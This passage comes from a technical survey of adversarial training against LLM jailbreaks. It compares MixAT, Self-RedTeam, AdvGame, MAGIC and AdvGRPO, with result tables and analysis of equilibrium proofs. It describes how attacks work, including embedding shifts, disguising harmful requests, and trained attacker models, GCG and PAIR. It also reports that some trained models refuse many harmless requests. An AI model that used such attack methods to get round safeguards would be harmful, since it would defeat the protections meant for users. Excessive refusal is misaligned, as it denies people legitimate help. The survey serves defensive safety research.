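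Searching over real text is slow, so some methods attack the embeddings instead. These are the vectors of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. They vary continuously, so PGD works on them, but the altered vectors usually correspond to no actual text. The MixAT method combines this search with rewording:

1. For each batch, use reworded harmful requests with probability α = 0.5 and plain ones otherwise.
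2. Shift the embeddings, within an l2 limit, in the direction that makes a harmful response more likely.
3. Update the model to make that response less likely and a safe response more likely, and include ordinary text to preserve its general abilities.

DualAT, a variant of MixAT, changes each training request with either a rewording or an embedding shift, but never both. It therefore covers the union of the two sets of permitted changes, while MixAT also covers their combinations.

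The union loss in the table is the share of 40 requests for which the plain request or at least one of six attacks produced harmful output. Compliance is the share of XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Training | Zephyr-7B: any attack succeeds | Zephyr-7B: compliance | Llama3-8B: any attack succeeds | Llama3-8B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 100% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
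| Embedding shifts only | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewordings only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| DualAT | 22.5% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

Combining the attacks clearly helps, since DualAT and MixAT have much lower union losses than either single-attack method. MixAT beats DualAT by only three requests on Zephyr and five on Llama, which is weak evidence that it is better. Helpfulness also drops a lot, with Llama3-8B refusing most of the harmless requests in XSTest after MixAT training.

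The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes. When the researchers generated all training attacks on the original model instead of updating them during training, the union loss rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama. (The main table lists 15% instead of 12.5% for the standard Zephyr run, a difference of one request.) MixAT updates its attacks during training but keeps its mixing probability α fixed, so an attack that remains successful gets no extra weight.

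### Attackers that learn

Four recent methods replace the fixed sources with a language model that learns to write attacks. They share most of the following loop:

1. Draw a request from a dataset of harmful and benign requests.
2. Have the attacker rewrite it without changing its meaning.
3. Have the defender respond to the rewrite without seeing the original.
4. Have a judge assess the response, and in most methods also check the rewrite.
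5. Update the players by reinforcement learning, so that outputs with high rewards become more likely.

Three of the methods have the attacker disguise benign requests too. Otherwise the defender could learn to refuse anything that looks like a rewrite.

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam uses one network as both attacker and defender. Half of the requests go to the defender unchanged, and the attacker rewrites the other half first. Each player reasons in private before it writes. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, apart from terms for following the output format and preserving the request's meaning. Because the same parameters receive opposite rewards from the two roles, the method normalises each role's rewards separately.

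In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue against sharing parameters between the attacker and the defender, because a network that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate networks. For each request, the attacker writes two versions and the defender gives two responses to each. A judge compares outputs in pairs instead of scoring them one by one, and training makes the preferred output more likely.

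AdvGame is also non-zero-sum. The attacker gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a benign one, so it has to make the defender mistake one type of request for the other. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good way to decline.

MAGIC, the method of Wen and colleagues, also uses separate networks but updates them in turn, switching every 15 steps. The attacker first learns from examples of 20 rewriting strategies, since the original model often refused to write attacks. Both players then train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several outputs for the same input and compares their rewards:

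advantage of output i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose three of four responses to a harmful request are refusals, each with a reward of 1.5, and the fourth is harmful, with a reward of −1.5. The refusals each get an advantage of 0.58 and the harmful response gets −1.73, so the update makes the harmful response less likely. If all four were refusals, every advantage would be zero, so the defender learns nothing from an attacker that never succeeds.

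Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Learning to Attack and Defend* by training the attacker alone before the defender starts to learn. Their method, AdvGRPO, then alternates between the two every ten steps. It scores several qualities separately, such as how harmful the response is and whether the attack keeps to the request, and normalises each score before adding them up. Removing a model's safeguards was not enough to make it a good attacker. One model without safeguards succeeded on only about 14% of requests against GPT-4.1, while a trained attacker succeeded on 70% to 80% with a single message.

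#### Results on one benchmark

All four papers test Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak, which contains harmful and benign requests disguised as jailbreaks. The test prompts are fixed, so they do not adapt to the defender.

| Method | Judge | Attack success before | Attack success after | Benign compliance before | Benign compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | WildGuard | 86.4% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
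| AdvGame | GPT-4o | 69.6% | 8.5% | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| MAGIC | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 19.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Benchmark's recommended classifier | 85.9% | 31.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Benchmark's recommended classifier | 85.9% | 21.2% | 99.2% | 88.8% |

A ranking across rows would be unreliable because the figures before training differ by up to 17 points for the same model. MAGIC also uses the same judge in this test as in training, which may favour it. Within each row, attack success falls far more than compliance. The larger AdvGRPO attacker produces a safer defender that also refuses more benign requests.

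AdvGame comes from researchers at Meta and AdvGRPO from researchers at Microsoft. Both papers test open-weight defenders with seven or eight billion parameters, so their attack mixes do not show what either company uses for the models it deploys.

#### What training the attacker adds

The fairest test of a changing mix of attacks compares training against a learning attacker with training against a fixed one. Liu and colleagues found that self-play reduced attack success against Qwen2.5-14B on WildJailbreak to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for the same training on static attacks. In AdvGame, training the attacker rather than keeping it fixed lowered attack success from 16.6% to 8.5%.

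In MAGIC, by contrast, the learning attacker mainly helped the defender tell harmful and benign requests apart. Replacing a frozen attacker with a learning one raised attack success from 12.7% to 19.8%, but it also raised benign compliance from 91.6% to 96.8% and XSTest compliance from 81.2% to 94.5%. Training on plain requests, with no rewriting, also gave 12.7% attack success but only 49.6% compliance with disguised benign requests.

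Other design choices can matter more than the attacker. When Paulus and colleagues scored responses one at a time instead of in pairs, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against the model trained with AdvGame rose to 30.8%. It rose to 49.5% when they generated training data with the latest networks instead of networks whose parameters were moving averages. Averaging parameters also made training much more stable in these runs.

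Few of these comparisons repeat the training often enough to measure chance variation. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran each version of AdvGRPO with three random seeds. With the full method, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Without the initial attacker training, it averaged 32.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the difference is only about one standard error. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, removing the initial attacker training raised attack success from 4.9% to 7.1%, a difference of about two standard errors.

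### What an exact equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that at an exact equilibrium of their zero-sum game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. In the theorem, an unsafe response earns the defender −1, a safe one earns between 0 and 1, and a refusal never earns less than 0. The attacker tries to make the defender's reward as low as possible. For a defender that always gives the same response to the same prompt, the proof has three steps:

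1. The defender could refuse everything and earn at least 0, so it earns at least 0 at equilibrium.
2. Suppose some prompt would produce an unsafe response. The attacker could switch to sending only that prompt, and the defender would earn −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so no such prompt exists.

The result extends to prompts that the attacker never sends because the attacker is free to switch to them. This step needs the zero-sum payoff, since an attacker with some other goal might have no reason to use a damaging prompt. The guarantee covers only prompts that the attacker is allowed to write, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and in training the attacker must preserve the meaning of a given request. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, so a harmful response that the judge rates as safe does not violate the theorem.

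Language models usually draw their responses at random, so the guarantee covers only the average value of the responses to each prompt. Suppose a game has two prompts. The only safe response to prompt 1 is a refusal worth 0, while for prompt 2 a safe, helpful answer is worth 1 and a harmful one is worth −1. The attacker always sends prompt 1, and the defender refuses it. If the defender received prompt 2, it would answer helpfully 70% of the time and harmfully 30% of the time, for an average of 0.4. The attacker gains nothing by switching to prompt 2, because that would raise the defender's average from 0 to 0.4. The defender gains nothing by improving its response to a prompt it never receives. This is therefore an equilibrium, even though 30% of the responses to prompt 2 would be harmful.

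MAGIC uses a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender's behaviour to be optimal after every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In the example, the defender would then have to answer prompt 2 helpfully every time. Wen and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium, every response the defender might give is safe. An optimal defender only gives responses that earn the highest reward, which is at least as high as the reward for refusing, and refusing never earns a negative reward.

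This result is stronger, but it requires an optimal response to every prompt, which already assumes most of the conclusion. The proof never uses the attacker's behaviour, so the result would hold even if the attacker sent the same prompt forever. It therefore does not explain why training an attacker should help.

Paulus and colleagues make a different claim, that AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium. They assume that each player can set the probability of every output independently and pays a penalty for departing from its original model. The defender's optimal response probabilities then have the form

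π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original model, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Every response that the original model could give keeps some probability, so even the exact equilibrium does not rule out harmful output. With β = 0.1, the value in their experiments, a reward lower by 1 divides a response's odds by about 22,000. Self-RedTeam also trains with such a penalty, although its theorem leaves it out.

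The uniqueness argument also assumes that the defender knows the original request and whether it was harmful, but the real defender sees only the rewrite. If the same rewrite could come from a harmful or a benign request, the best response depends on how often the attacker produces it from each. The defender's problem then depends on the attacker, although the argument requires it to be independent.

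### Why training does not establish an equilibrium

Confirming an equilibrium requires showing that no permitted prompt does better than the ones the attacker already uses. This is the attack search problem again, and the set of permitted prompts is too large to check. Reinforcement learning samples only a small part of it, and Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both stop after 200 training steps. Subgame perfection requires the defender to respond optimally even to prompts that never come up in training, but those prompts give it no direct signal.

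A high success rate against the training opponent does not reliably show that training is approaching the safe region either. Liu and colleagues cite the defender's share of harmless responses, which levels off near 100%, as evidence that it is. But their defender trained on static attacks reached nearly perfect scores even faster and did worse on other attacks. In Self-RedTeam, the two players also share parameters, so neither can change its strategy without affecting the other.

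The attacker may have stopped exploring. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches even while the defender kept learning. Two methods for keeping its choice of words varied did not solve this, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies instead. Self-play seems to help in some settings. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, but when both sides learned, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

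The trained defenders are still vulnerable to other attacks. PAIR, which uses a language model to revise a prompt repeatedly, succeeded on 10.8% of requests against the 14B Self-RedTeam model. It succeeded on 25.3% against the 7B MAGIC model, down from 44.4% before training. Against AdvGame's Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, but GCG's fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. AdvGame trains only on readable text, and GCG's prompts are often unreadable.

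The single-prompt theorems do not cover conversations with several turns. In a multi-turn test of MAGIC, at least one of ten attack strategies succeeded on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9% before training. More generally, published defences have tended to remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

In the earlier error budget, successful prompts that the attacker misses add to the search gap γ, and imperfect reinforcement learning adds to the training error δ. A judge's mistakes add further error that the budget does not include.

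### One attacker instead of a weighted set

None of the five methods keeps a population of attackers, and none has a regret bound.

| Method | Where attacks come from during training | How the mix changes |
|---|---|---|
| MixAT | Rewordings and embedding shifts | Fixed probabilities |
| Self-RedTeam | The current shared network, plus plain requests | The network learns; the share of plain requests is fixed |
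| AdvGame | One attacker, averaged over recent parameters | The attacker learns |
| MAGIC | One attacker, trained first on 20 strategies | The attacker learns |
| AdvGRPO | One attacker, trained first on its own | The attacker learns |

A single learning attacker can forget an attack once the defender resists it, and the defender can then lose that resistance. Double oracle and policy-space response oracles avoid this by keeping old attackers. In the MAGIC experiments, Wen and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. The resulting table is close to the data these methods need, but they used it to track progress rather than to choose a mixture. Liu and colleagues cite a method by Zizhao Wang and colleagues (2025) that does train with a population, for agents that must resist malicious instructions hidden in outside data.

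Paulus and colleagues describe a language-model training method called SPPO, which uses multiplicative weights to find an equilibrium between competing response policies, not to weight attacks.

Regret-based weights would be easiest to try on MixAT, which has a short list of attack sources. The designer could use each source's success rate on validation requests as the payoff, since it lies between 0 and 1 as the theorem requires. But if the payoff counted only harmful output, a model that refuses everything would have zero loss against every source. The single-network optimum τ would then be zero, and a useless model would satisfy the guarantee. One remedy is to add disguised benign requests to the list as another attack, with the share wrongly refused as its loss.

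The weights could also make training much slower. After MixAT training, plain requests and rewordings never succeeded against Zephyr, but GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time. If those rates persisted for 20 rounds with η = 1 and equal starting weights, GCG would receive 86% of the training. Using GCG for 10% of the training raised the training time from about 2 hours to 16.
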